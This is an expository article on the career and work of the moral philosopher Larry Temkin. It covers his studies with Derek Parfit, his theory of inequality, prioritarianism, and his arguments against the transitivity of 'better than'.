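# Larry Temkin: The Career and Work of a Moral Philosopher

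## Education, Derek Parfit and academic career

Larry Temkin is an American moral philosopher and Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Most of his work concerns how to judge whether one outcome is better than another. In *Inequality* (1993) he asks when one situation is worse than another with respect to equality. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012) he asks whether "better than" must work like "taller than", so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) is about what people in rich countries should do for poor people far away, given that aid sometimes does harm.

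Economists as well as philosophers discuss these books, partly because in the second one Temkin attacks an assumption behind standard theories of rational choice. In a blog post quoted on Ben Yeoh's podcast site, Then Do Better, the economist Tyler Cowen called that book "the most important work in choice theory and social choice in some time". Cowen added that he had disagreed with Temkin twenty-two years earlier but now accepted much of the critique. The third book drew different readers because in it Temkin questions parts of effective altruism, a movement he had supported. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and act on what they find.

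### Training and the work with Parfit

Temkin earned an honours BA from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1975, graduating first in his class, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre for practical ethics. He studied at Oxford in 1978–79 and received his PhD from Princeton in 1983. He wrote his dissertation under Derek Parfit, and their relationship shaped much of his later career.

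Parfit (1942–2017) came to philosophy from history and never took a philosophy degree. He spent his career at All Souls, an Oxford college that has no undergraduates and whose fellows can devote themselves to research. In *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, Jonathan Dancy (2020) judges that Parfit's first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), made him one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. *Reasons and Persons* discusses, among other things, cases in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Parfit also opened up population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people.

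Parfit, an Oxford fellow, could supervise Temkin at Princeton because he also taught there as a visiting professor. Jeff McMahan, another of Parfit's early students, describes his supervision in *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him*. Parfit would begin by saying that the draft was excellent and could go into the thesis almost unchanged. He would then raise objections as if they were minor, though to McMahan they seemed to destroy the argument, and immediately suggest ways to rebuild it. In the early 1980s, when Parfit was teaching at Princeton for a semester, McMahan visited for a day. They had a pizza delivered and talked philosophy for twelve hours.

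Yeoh introduces Temkin as Parfit's first PhD student. This may well be right, but the biographies of Temkin at Oxford and Rutgers do not repeat it, and McMahan's dates complicate it. Parfit officially supervised McMahan's doctoral work at Oxford for two terms, up to the summer of 1979, four years before Temkin received his degree. McMahan then moved to Cambridge, where Bernard Williams supervised him, and by his own account he was still years from finishing when Parfit completed *Reasons and Persons*. Temkin was therefore probably not the first doctoral student Parfit supervised, though he may have been the first to finish with Parfit as official supervisor.

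The association lasted for the rest of Parfit's life. In the interview with Yeoh, recorded in July 2022, Temkin called Parfit a mentor and his closest friend in philosophy for 40 years. He also said he had spent 15 years on his first book, *Inequality*, and 30 on his second, *Rethinking the Good*. Counting back from publication, he would have started them in about 1978 and 1982, while he was a student. *Rethinking the Good* grew out of an article on the Mere Addition Paradox, Parfit's puzzle about adding people to a population.

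Between 2007 and 2014 Parfit taught at Rutgers five times, for seven weeks each time. McMahan, who was Parfit's landlord during those visits, recalls that Parfit had extensive contact with Temkin in the last decade of Parfit's life, because the problems of *Rethinking the Good* were close to what Parfit was then working on. When Temkin was about to send the thousand-page manuscript to press, Parfit emailed him further comments on every page. Temkin protested, and Parfit asked whether he didn't want the book to be as good as it could be. Temkin said no, and added, "I want my book to be done." The story is from David Edmonds's biography of Parfit, as retold in *Imperfect Parfit* (2024), a review in The Philosophers' Magazine.

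There was also some friction over credit. McMahan remembers Parfit as generous in acknowledging other people's ideas, but notes that Temkin reports a conflicting experience with Parfit's citation practices. McMahan explains this by saying that Parfit had little sense of what belonged to whom, and offers as evidence the CDs that Parfit took from McMahan's house in his luggage.

Temkin has written about Parfit for more than a quarter of a century. His 56-page essay in *Reading Parfit* (1997), a collection edited by Dancy, already had the title *Rethinking the Good*, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Larry S. Temkin*. Parfit had meant to reply to every contributor. According to Dancy, the replies grew until they and the essays would have filled three volumes, and Parfit withdrew them to write a book of his own, so Temkin's essay was published without a reply. Temkin and Goodrich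 later wrote an encyclopedia entry, *Derek Parfit* (2013). The encyclopedia's first edition dates from 2013, but the current version of the entry must be later because it gives the date of Parfit's death.

The essay *Population Ethics Forty Years On* followed in 2022, in a volume on Parfit's legacy. Its subtitle refers to lessons from "box ethics", meaning the diagrams of population ethics in which a box's width shows the number of people and its height shows how well off they are. Temkin's most personal piece on Parfit is *To Derek, with Love*, a chapter in *Derek Parfit*, in which McMahan (2025) collected memoirs by Parfit's family and closest friends.

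### Rice, Rutgers and retirement

Temkin began his teaching career at Rice University in Houston and moved in 2000 to Rutgers, where he chaired the philosophy department from 2014 to 2017. His doctoral students included Nick Beckstead, who became an early leading figure at the Centre for Effective Altruism and, by 2022, chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Temkin therefore had first-hand knowledge of effective altruism well before he published his doubts about it.

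The evidence indicates that Temkin retired from Rutgers in the academic year 2022–23. Some biographical summaries wrongly end his professorship in 2017, probably confusing his retirement with the end of his term as chair. In July 2022 Temkin told Yeoh, "I'm retiring." Karen Bennett, the department's chair, wrote in the Rutgers Philosophy Department's *Fall 2022 Newsletter* (2022) that he was one of four colleagues retiring "this year". Despite the newsletter's title, Bennett must have written the letter in early 2023, because it mentions first-year students well into their second semester. By the following autumn the department was calling him recently retired. Rutgers University's profile *Larry S. Temkin* gives him the emeritus title but lists his 2022 book as forthcoming, which could suggest that he retired earlier, but most likely somebody updated only part of the page.

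On 27 October 2023 the Rutgers Philosophy Department held a conference in his honour (*Newsletter Fall 2023*, 2023). The moral philosophers McMahan, Shelly Kagan, Frances Kamm, Jacob Ross and Gustaf Arrhenius spoke. The department also announced a paperback of *Being Good in a World of Need* for early 2024 and a Chinese translation for later that year.

### Fellowships, teaching and outside lectures

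Temkin has held many visiting fellowships. Two were at Oxford colleges: All Souls, where Parfit worked, and Corpus Christi, for Hilary Term (January to March) 2018. He took up the Corpus Christi fellowship soon after giving the 2017 Uehiro Lectures, an Oxford series in practical ethics from which his third book developed. In the United States he held fellowships at the National Humanities Center in North Carolina, Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, and the National Institutes of Health. The Australian National University and the Danforth Foundation, an American educational charity, also supported him. In 2011–12 he was the Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Professor for Distinguished Teaching at Princeton's Center for Human Values.

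Temkin has won eight major teaching awards, according to *Larry Temkin*, a staff profile from the Rutgers Philosophy Department. The four it names include Rice's George R. Brown Prize for Excellence in Teaching and Rutgers's award for contributions to undergraduate education.

Unusually for a philosopher of his kind, Temkin has also spoken to the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the National Institutes of Health and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a centre for health statistics funded by the Gates Foundation. These organizations seem to be interested in his view that inequality is fundamentally about how individuals fare compared with one another, and only as a result of that about gaps between groups. This matters for health statistics because two regions can have the same average life expectancy even if, in one of them, some people die at 40 and others at 90,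 and a comparison of regional averages would miss this. Both the Oxford Uehiro Centre and Rutgers University state that the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation adopted his individualistic approach in measuring the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide estimate of the health that people lose to illness and injury. The statements come from short biographies introducing him as a speaker or colleague and are nearly identical, so they are good evidence that his work influenced the measurements but weaker evidence of how much.

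Temkin kept lecturing around the time of his retirement. In autumn 2022 he spoke on effective altruism and the collapse of FTX in the graduate seminar of Peter Singer, whose arguments for giving to the distant poor did much to inspire the movement. That term he also lectured on his new book at Washington University in St. Louis.

### Outcomes, consequentialism and pluralism

Throughout his work, Temkin uses the term *outcome* to mean a whole way the world might go, judged as better or worse than another. For example, a group of ten people might face two policies, and we can assume that numbers measure how well each person's life goes. The first policy leaves everyone at 60, for a total of 600. The second leaves five people at 100 and five at 30, for a total of 650. Someone who cares only about the total will call the second outcome better, but someone who also cares about equality may call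 the first one better.

*Consequentialism* links either verdict to action. It is the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. In Dancy's phrase, it "grounds the right on the good". Suppose the second outcome really is better, but an official can bring it about only by breaking a promise to the five people who will end up at 30. A consequentialist will count any harm the broken promise does, such as damage to public trust, and if the outcome is still better, will conclude that the official should break the promise. Many people think the official has some obligation to keep the promise, however the outcomes compare.

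Temkin is one of them, because he is a pluralist. Pluralists believe that several distinct values matter, such as welfare, fairness and duty, and that none reduces to another. A consequentialist can agree that equality and welfare both make an outcome better, as in the example of the ten people. But the two views conflict if a duty can bind us even when breaking it would lead to the better outcome.

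Yeoh asked Temkin how much a life is worth, using Britain's National Health Service as an example. The NHS will generally pay for a treatment if it costs less than about £30,000 for each year of good-quality life it adds. It makes exceptions for premature babies, whose care can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and for rare genetic diseases. If a year of life for a premature baby costs £300,000, the same money could buy ten years for other patients.

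Temkin thought this the wrong question. Adding up the years measures efficiency, not fairness, he said, so the larger total doesn't settle the matter. He also objected to the way the problem takes the health budget as given. Societies that tell doctors to choose between a costly patient and several cheaper ones also spend a billion dollars on a football stadium and let rich people buy jets and private islands, and he wanted people to look at those trade-offs. Even in an imaginary world without such inequalities, he would decline to name a price and would ask what gives everyone a fair chance to live.

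A health official with a fixed budget might object that this doesn't help them decide what to fund. Temkin grants part of the point, since societies do in effect put a price on life whenever they decide whether to straighten a dangerous bend in a road. He said he would give the numbers more weight if the only choice really were between twelve lives and one. He doesn't offer a formula for how much more, and a pluralist of his kind can hardly have one, because a formula would treat fairness and welfare as amounts of a single thing.

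He takes the same view of people. He thinks a good life must go reasonably well in several respects, just as the best all-round gymnast can't be superb on the parallel bars but hopeless at everything else. He also uses this comparison in *Rethinking the Good*. He applied the view to his teacher, Parfit, who had given nearly everything to philosophy and did not regret it. "I love Derek," he told Yeoh, "but I would never have wanted to be Derek."

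## Inequality: when is one situation more unequal than another?

Temkin's first book, *Inequality* (1993), began as his 1983 dissertation of the same title, written under Parfit. Most philosophers who wrote about equality asked whether it is desirable, or what people should have equal amounts of, such as income, welfare or opportunity. Temkin asked how to tell when one situation is worse than another with respect to inequality. His answer is that equality is complex, individualistic and comparative. The essay *Inequality* (Temkin, 2001) summarises the argument.

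Some comparisons are easy. If everyone is equally deserving, then in terms of inequality, it is worse for some people to have less than others than for everyone to have the same, and a large gap is worse than a small one. Comparisons are harder when the gap stays the same but the number of people on each side of it changes. Temkin imagines one situation in which a few people are badly off and the rest are well off, a second in which half are badly off and half are well off, and a third in which nearly everyone is badly off and a few are well off.

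Temkin finds plausible reasons for ranking the situations in three different ways. On one view, the inequality gets steadily less bad as the number of badly off people grows. When only a few people are badly off, the inequality looks pointless, because they bear the whole burden of it and the majority could end it by giving up very little. Temkin suspects that this view helps explain why people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, since we react most strongly when someone singles out a small group, and women are half the population.

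The situations can also seem to get worse and then better, since the first and last are almost perfectly equal apart from a few people. Or they can seem to get steadily worse, because more and more people are worse off than the best off. When Temkin asks audiences to name the worst periods of inequality in history, many say medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury while masses of peasants struggle.

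### Complaints and how to combine them

Temkin makes these reactions more exact with the idea of a *complaint*. People have a complaint about inequality if they are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The size of a complaint depends on whether we compare the person with the average, with the best off, or with everyone who is better off. To judge the whole situation, we can add up the complaints, add them with extra weight for larger ones, or count only those of the worst off.

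Suppose that ten equally deserving people are each at level 10 or level 5. At first one person is at level 5, then five people are, then nine. The average falls from 9.5 to 7.5 to 5.5, so each worse-off person's complaint against the average shrinks from 4.5 to 2.5 to 0.5. Each one's complaint against the best off stays at 5.

| How complaints count | One person at 5 | Five people at 5 | Nine people at 5 | Inequality gets |
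|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the best off, added | 5 | 25 | 45 | steadily worse |
| Against the average, added | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | worse, then better |
| Against everyone better off, added | 45 | 125 | 45 | worse, then better |
| Against the average, squared and then added | 20.25 | 31.25 | 2.25 | worse, then better |
| The worst off's complaint against the average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | steadily better |

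Squaring is one way to give large complaints extra weight. The three comparisons and three ways of combining them make nine measures, and Temkin adds others that don't use complaints, such as the total distance from the nearest equal situation. In the 2001 essay he counts at least twelve "aspects" of inequality, which is what he means by calling equality complex. He grants that these conflicts might lead someone to conclude that the notion is largely inconsistent, but he thinks each aspect captures something an egalitarian can't easily dismiss. The arithmetic shows that nobody can rank the three situations without choosing a measure. It is less clear that all twelve aspects belong to a single ideal, since some may be mistakes.

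In *Measuring inequality by counting 'complaints'*, Devooght (2002) reports a questionnaire in which a considerable majority of students answered as if they were comparing people with the average and giving extra weight to large complaints. Oddly, this combination makes the situation with nine badly off people the least unequal of the three, although it has the medieval pattern that Temkin's audiences often call the worst. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the gap between a king and a serf was enormous and the audiences may have been reacting to the poverty as well as the inequality. But they make it hard to believe that people judge inequality by a single measure.

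Economists found the idea useful. In *Complaints and inequality*, Cowell and Ebert (2002) showed that a small set of axioms can capture Temkin's principles, and derived a new class of inequality indices from them. *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (2006), a working paper from the London School of Economics, connects complaints with the Gini index, the most familiar measure of income inequality. If each person has a complaint against everyone better off, the complaints add up to the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. Dividing that sum by the average income and by the square of the population gives the Gini index. For the three situations in the illustration, the index is about 0.05, 0.17 and 0.08.

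Temkin would still reject the Gini index as a full account of how bad inequality is. If everyone's income grows a hundredfold, the index stays the same, so by that measure a gap of 9 for someone at level 1 is no worse than a gap of 900 for someone at level 100. Temkin agrees that a given gap matters more when the person on the wrong side of it is poor, but he doesn't think it matters a hundred times more. The index also stays the same if the population doubles and the pattern of incomes doesn't change. Temkin thinks the doubling makes the inequality worse, because twice as many people are then worse off than others through no fault of their own.

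It dismayed Temkin that aid might make inequality worse. The real world resembles the situation with nine badly off people, and aid may raise only some of them. Moving from nine people at level 5 to five people at that level leaves nobody worse off, yet the sum of complaints against the average rises from 4.5 to 12.5. Temkin thinks it almost certain that, once we take every plausible aspect of inequality into account, a world where half the people are badly off is worse with respect to equality than one where all but a few are. He would still support the aid, but for reasons other than equality. He also doubts that the choice is so stark, citing a 1998 United Nations estimate that basic education, health care, food, water and sanitation for everyone would cost less than 4 per cent of the combined wealth of the 225 richest people.

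### Individuals, groups and health statistics

Temkin calls equality individualistic, meaning that the basic comparisons are between persons. People who learn that he works on inequality tend to ask which groups he means, such as blacks and whites, women and men, or Americans and Ethiopians. But white people may be better off than black people on average while some white people are much worse off than some black people. An egalitarian should then favour transfers from better-off whites to worse-off blacks, but should normally oppose transfers from worse-off whites to better-off blacks. Temkin accepts that governments may need to think in terms of groups when they fight discrimination, but his claim is about who is ultimately owed something.

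Even when we compare only two people, we must decide whether to compare their whole lives or parts of them. Most writers compare whole lives. Temkin imagines God giving one faithful servant forty years of blessings and another, equally deserving, forty years of misery, and then swapping them for the next forty years. Their lives are equal as a whole, but he thinks the arrangement is still objectionable. So he would sometimes compare people at the same moment, or at the same stage of life, such as one person's youth with another's. The choice affects what the young owe the elderly, who may be worse off than the young now but no worse off over their whole lives.

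Temkin's official biographies, including the one on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2017 Lectures* page, link the individualistic approach to the Global Burden of Disease. Yeoh, on Then Do Better, instead describes an influence on how the World Health Organization, and perhaps eventually China, viewed access to healthcare. Neither page names a WHO document or identifies which calculation changed. These details matter because a total of lost health doesn't by itself measure inequality. A technical paper that credits Temkin and compares individuals would be much better evidence.

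### The levelling down objection

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp compares a world where everyone is at welfare level 9 with one where half the people are at 99 and half at 100. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that the first world is better in one respect, though everyone in it is far worse off. A harsher version compares a world where half the people are blind with one where everyone is. The levelling down objection is that equality has no value in itself, because making the better off worse off improves nothing if no one gains.

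Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. But he does not think we should therefore blind the sighted, because "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." An egalitarian who is also a pluralist can think that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), Temkin also traces the objection's apparent strength to an assumption he calls the Slogan: a situation can't be worse in any way unless it is worse, in some way, for somebody. If this were true, equality by itself couldn't improve anything, but Temkin argues that it is false.

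Temkin begins with a puzzle of Parfit's. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. If it uses them up, its children have worse lives than the later children would have had. But they are different children, who would not have existed otherwise, so using up the resources is worse for none of them. Most people still think it is a worse policy. A defender of the Slogan can limit it to cases where the same people exist either way, so Temkin needs a case of that kind.

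Temkin imagines two afterlives. To put numbers on them, suppose that in the first the saints are at level 80 and the sinners at 20, as they deserve. In the second, the saints are still at 80 but the sinners are at 90. The second afterlife is much better for the sinners and worse for nobody. Yet most people would find something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone.

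John Broome answered that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin found this unconvincing. The saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing about the sinners, or they might know and, being saints, be glad for them. He also considered an afterlife with no saints, in which sinners fare splendidly. If that is unjust, the injustice can only be bad for the sinners, which is absurd. Broome replied that justice concerns only how people fare relative to each other, so a world of happy sinners is not unjust. Temkin thinks this leaves out our belief that a punishment can be too severe for a crime whatever happens to anyone else.

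Crisp gave a better answer, because he keeps the levelling down objection while giving up the Slogan. He replaces the Slogan with a "welfarist restriction": when the same people exist either way, nothing that leaves someone *undeservedly* worse off can count in an outcome's favour unless it makes someone else better off. Taking the sinners down from 90 to 20 can count as an improvement because it gives them what they deserve, but blinding the sighted can't, because they don't deserve it and it helps nobody.

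In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) objected that Crisp's exception for desert is ad hoc. Once Crisp admits one value that doesn't depend on anyone's welfare, he needs a reason to exclude fairness. That is a reasonable demand, and Crisp can no longer rely on the general thought that only welfare matters. But the example of the saints and sinners doesn't show that equality is also such a value. Someone who is certain that blinding people improves nothing can use that as evidence against equality, much as Temkin uses his certainty about the saints as evidence against the Slogan. Temkin has shown that the objection is not a proof, but each side still relies on a judgment that the other doesn't share.

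### Prioritarianism and comparative fairness

Many people who take the objection seriously adopt a view that Temkin described in his thesis. On this view, we want each person to do as well as possible, but a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. He called it "extended humanitarianism", because humanitarians mainly want to relieve suffering. Parfit called it the "priority view", first in an unpublished 1989 manuscript and then in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* In the 2000 essay, Temkin adopted Parfit's emphasis but changed the name to "prioritarianism", which he admitted was inelegant. He was probably the first to use the word in print, and it has become the standard term.

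The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* dates the intensive debate about prioritarianism to Parfit's lecture. In a note to his 2001 essay, Temkin points out that he finished the relevant chapter of his thesis seven years before Parfit's manuscript, and that the chapter makes many of the points for which people credit Parfit. Parfit (1997) acknowledges him as one of seventeen people whose ideas or comments had helped with the lecture. Thomas Nagel had written about giving priority to the worst off before either of them, in 1979. Temkin still has a strong claim to have worked out the view first, and Parfit, as his supervisor, would have known the chapter, but it was Parfit's lecture that made other philosophers take notice.

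A prioritarian sees nothing good in levelling down, because it benefits nobody. Crisp ended a generous review of *Inequality* in the Times Literary Supplement by writing that Temkin's distinction between the two views "marks the end of egalitarianism as a coherent political doctrine". Temkin hoped Crisp was wrong. Part of his reply, taken from Ingmar Persson, is that prioritarians also break with the idea behind the Slogan. Suppose we can raise one person from 10 to 15 or another from 50 to 55. The benefit is the same size, but prioritarians think the outcome is better if the poorer person gets it. So they too think the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people gain.

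Temkin's main reason for keeping equality is that prioritarians don't care how people fare relative to each other. They would approve of huge gains for the very best off, as long as these took nothing from anyone worse off. The word *comparative* refers to this concern with how people fare relative to each other. If Temkin gives one daughter one piece of candy and her sister two, the first will say "unfair!" He thinks concern for equality is the part of our concern for fairness that her complaint expresses, so he doesn't object to deserved inequalities. Parents who freely make sacrifices so that their children will live better than they did have suffered no unfairness.

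Crisp thought that even priority for the worse off stops applying at some point. If we can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to ten thousand still richer ones, he saw no reason to favour the less rich group, because neither group needs our compassion. Temkin replied with another story about his daughters, who both have wonderful lives. Andrea is a little luckier than Becky in everything, and finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed. He doesn't pity Becky, so compassion can't be his reason for doing this.

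A prioritarian would favour Becky too, and just as strongly whoever else existed. Temkin thinks it matters whether the sisters are the two luckiest people in the world or the two unluckiest. In his view, there is more reason to want Becky to find the money if everyone else is better off than they are. Readers who share this reaction have a reason to care about equality as well as priority, though those who don't will probably find prioritarianism sufficient.

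Critics have asked what explains this reaction. Crisp suggested that our sense of comparative fairness grew out of envy, which sympathy then extended to other people. Temkin answered that we sympathise with people's complaints only when we already think them reasonable, and that he can condemn the inequality between an ancient clan leader and his followers without envying either. Hausman (2014) raised a harder question about two hikers, the happier of whom is lucky enough to see an eagle. If it would have been better had the other hiker seen it instead, why? Calling the result comparatively unfair doesn't explain this if "unfair" only means "unequal". Temkin means somewhat more by it, since he doesn't count deserved inequalities as unfair. But neither hiker deserved the eagle, and in cases like this he offers no deeper explanation of why the inequality is bad.

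## Rethinking the Good: must "better than" be transitive?

In 1977, as a graduate student, Temkin began to doubt transitivity, the principle that if each thing in a series is better than the next, the first must be better than the last. His doubt came from Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which compares three populations.

Matthew Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, places the populations on two continents. Suppose, for illustration, that world A has ten billion people on one continent, all very well off. World A+ has the same people, just as well off, and a second continent with ten billion others whose lives are worse but still worth living. In world B, the same twenty billion people are all equally well off, at a level below A but above the average in A+.

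| World | First ten billion people | Second ten billion people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it adds people with worthwhile lives and takes nothing from anyone. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and people are better off on average. Yet many people think A is better than B. If B were better, we could repeat the steps, doubling the population and lowering its welfare a little each time, until we reached a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that some such population would be better than ten billion flourishing people.

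If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgment that A+ is no worse than A. Parfit inferred that at least one of the three judgments must be false, but Temkin thought that all three might be true and transitivity false.

Temkin told Yeoh on Then Do Better that he took the idea to three philosophers he admired. Thomas Nagel gave him a look he remembers as a "mixture of pity and contempt" and said he wouldn't understand anyone who claimed such a thing. T. M. Scanlon was gentler but thought transitivity was true by definition. Parfit, whose paradox it was, also said transitivity couldn't be false. Temkin dropped the idea for several years, until some students drew him back to it. Yeoh repeats a story, which he calls mythology, that Parfit read Temkin's write-up halfway up a mountain in India and decided Temkin might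 be right.

In *Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox* (1987), Temkin argued that the paradox had implications Parfit had not realised. His explanation relies on the idea that equality is "essentially comparative", which Dancy (2005) discusses in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*. When we compare A+ with A, the inequality in A+ hardly seems objectionable, because it exists only through the addition of people whose lives are worth living. When we compare A+ with B, where the same people could all be equal, the inequality seems bad. So the same inequality counts against A+ in one comparison but not in the other. A critic can reject this explanation by insisting that the inequality is bad in both comparisons, and bad enough to make A+ worse than A. That reply doesn't work against Temkin's best-known argument, because it involves neither equality nor different populations.

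### Torture and mosquito bites

Stuart Rachels became interested in the subject through Temkin's article and devised the first argument of this kind in a 1993 Oxford thesis. Temkin credits him in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014), a summary of the 2012 book. Temkin has put his own version to thousands of people as two questions.

Temkin first asks people whether they would prefer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter, more intense pain, although he doesn't tell them how intense it is or how long it lasts. Then he asks them to imagine a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month. They can add either two years of excruciating torture, which a pill will make them forget, or one more bite a month. Over 95 per cent again agree, choosing the extra bite however long the life.

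The answers to the first question form a chain. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder pain, which seem better than eight years of still milder pain, and so on, until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. After 20 doublings, the pain would last about 2.1 million years. If "better than" is transitive, the two years of torture are better than the mosquito bites, which almost nobody believes.

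Three beliefs therefore conflict. One is that a small reduction in the intensity of a pain doesn't make up for a large increase in its length. Another is that two years of torture are worse than a trivial discomfort of any length. The third is that "better than" is transitive. Temkin calls the two beliefs about pain the First and Second Standard Views, and he also states them for benefits and for numbers of people.

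Twenty steps are probably too few. If torture is a thousand times as intense as a mosquito bite, each of twenty equal steps has to cut the intensity by 29 per cent, which is not a slight change. With cuts of 10 per cent, the chain needs 66 steps, and the final discomfort lasts about ten billion times as long as the universe has existed. Perhaps no one has reliable intuitions about such a long duration.

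Temkin's answer is that we can spread the suffering over many people alive at the same time. Richard Kraut discusses one such case in a review also titled *Rethinking the Good*. It starts by comparing ten people who are severely depressed six days a week with fifty who are slightly less depressed five days a week. Each later group is larger and less depressed, until a very large number of people feel "pretty down once a month". If the group grows fivefold at each of seven steps, the last one has 781,250 people. These steps are coarse too, but we don't have to imagine anyone living longer than an ordinary lifetime.

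Temkin knows that people often make intransitive judgments by mistake, and cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on this, but he doesn't think they are mistaken here. When people compare neighbouring pains, they use additive aggregation, adding up the benefits and burdens so that enough small ones can outweigh a large one. In effect, they multiply intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they instead ask what each pain would do to a life. Each itch is gone before the next one comes, so Temkin compares the bites to straws placed on a camel's back, with each blown away before the next is added. The camel's back would eventually break if the straws piled up, but this way it never will.

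Many utilitarians and some economists would say that people should simply keep adding up the harms, and that enough bites really are worse than the torture. Temkin grants that this is consistent. But additive aggregation also implies that it would be an improvement if one innocent person suffered years of agony and died, as long as a large enough number of people with wonderful lives each got one more lick of a lollipop. Temkin rejects that verdict on the lollipop case, which appears on the book's cover.

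### Two views of goodness

Temkin thinks that whether transitivity holds depends on the structure of goodness. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could in principle score each outcome without looking at the alternatives, just as we can measure one person's height without measuring anyone else. The better outcome would have the higher score, so "better than" would be transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on which outcomes are being compared. An outcome's value may then differ from one comparison to the next, so "better than" need not be transitive.

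Temkin illustrates this with ten billion people at level 1,000 who are deciding whether to populate another planet. We can call three of their options P, Q and R.

| Option | Existing people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,100 | 800 (group C) |
| Q | 800 | 1,100 (group C) |
| R | 800 | 1,100 (group D) |

He judges them by a "narrow person-affecting view", on which we should make the people who will exist anyway as well off as possible, and a new person is harmed only if that same person could have been better off. P and Q are equally good, because the same people exist in both and one group gains what the other loses. Q and R are equally good, because the existing people are at 800 in both and neither new group could have been better off. But P is better than R, because the existing people are 300 points better off and group C, who would not exist in R, have no complaint. On an Internal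 Aspects View, all three would get the same score, since each has ten billion people at 1,100 and ten billion at 800.

Temkin admits that the narrow view fails in other cases, such as Parfit's puzzle about using up resources. He had also argued, in defending equality, that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. As a pluralist, he can still give the narrow view weight in some comparisons, but someone who rejects it altogether will not find the example troubling.

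He supports it with a story about two infinite worlds. In the first, everyone spends one day in hell and then eternity in heaven, but so many people keep arriving that from the second day on, two thirds of the population is always in hell. In the second, everyone spends one day in heaven and then eternity in hell, but two thirds of the population is always in heaven. The second world is better on every day, yet the first is better for every person. Temkin has no doubt that the first is better, and concludes that we must sometimes consider how particular people fare as well as how much happiness there is. At the least, the story shows that a world can't always be better both when it is better on every day and when it is better for every person, though most people would call each principle obvious.

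Other philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between the two views explains. Oscar Horta, in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, defends the Internal Aspects View against both the person-affecting cases and the chains of pains. Toby Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the rival view gives very limited support to intransitivity. This seems right, because values that change with the comparison may still produce a transitive ranking, so Temkin needs his examples as well as his theory. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues that transitivity can fail even on an Internal Aspects View. In his *Reply to Persson*, Temkin objects that Persson's version gives up much of what attracts people to the view.

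For years Temkin claimed that transitivity is false. In the book he retreats to the claim that several beliefs are jointly inconsistent and at least one must be given up. He compares himself to a juggler with too many precious balls, who lets one fall, can't bear to lose it, and catches it only by dropping another. He does firmly conclude that the meaning of "better" doesn't settle whether "better than" is transitive. He also considers saying that transitivity never applied to these comparisons, which would save the principle but make it almost as useless in practice as if it were false. He says the book "offers little guidance" on where to go next.

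### Expected utility theory

Much of economics and game theory rests on expected utility theory, according to which a rational choice maximises the value of possible results weighted by their probability. To apply it, we need a number for each outcome. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, we can't assign such numbers, because A's would have to be higher than itself. The theory's transitivity axiom concerns a rational person's preferences, while Temkin's arguments concern which outcomes are better. But if people always preferred the better of two outcomes, their preferences would form the same cycle.

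Ordinary reasoning depends on transitivity too. Someone choosing among seven cars may compare two, discard the worse one, compare the better one with the next, and continue until one car remains after six comparisons. This method works only if a discarded car can't be better than the final winner.

Temkin told Yeoh that the book challenges at least three of the theory's axioms. The Essentially Comparative View also threatens the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how A compares with B doesn't depend on how either compares with C. This principle is different from the similarly named independence axiom in standard versions of expected utility theory, which concerns gambles. Under that axiom, if x is at least as good as y, then a gamble offering x or z is at least as good as one offering y or z at the same odds.

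Temkin also challenges continuity, the axiom that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. In a 2001 paper he imagined a series of incomes that falls from over $1 million a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems worth a small risk of losing one. But he thinks no chance of gaining a dollar is worth any risk, however tiny, of losing everything. He argued that if we accept the small gambles, along with transitivity and the principle that we can substitute equally good prizes, we must also accept the gamble that risks everything.

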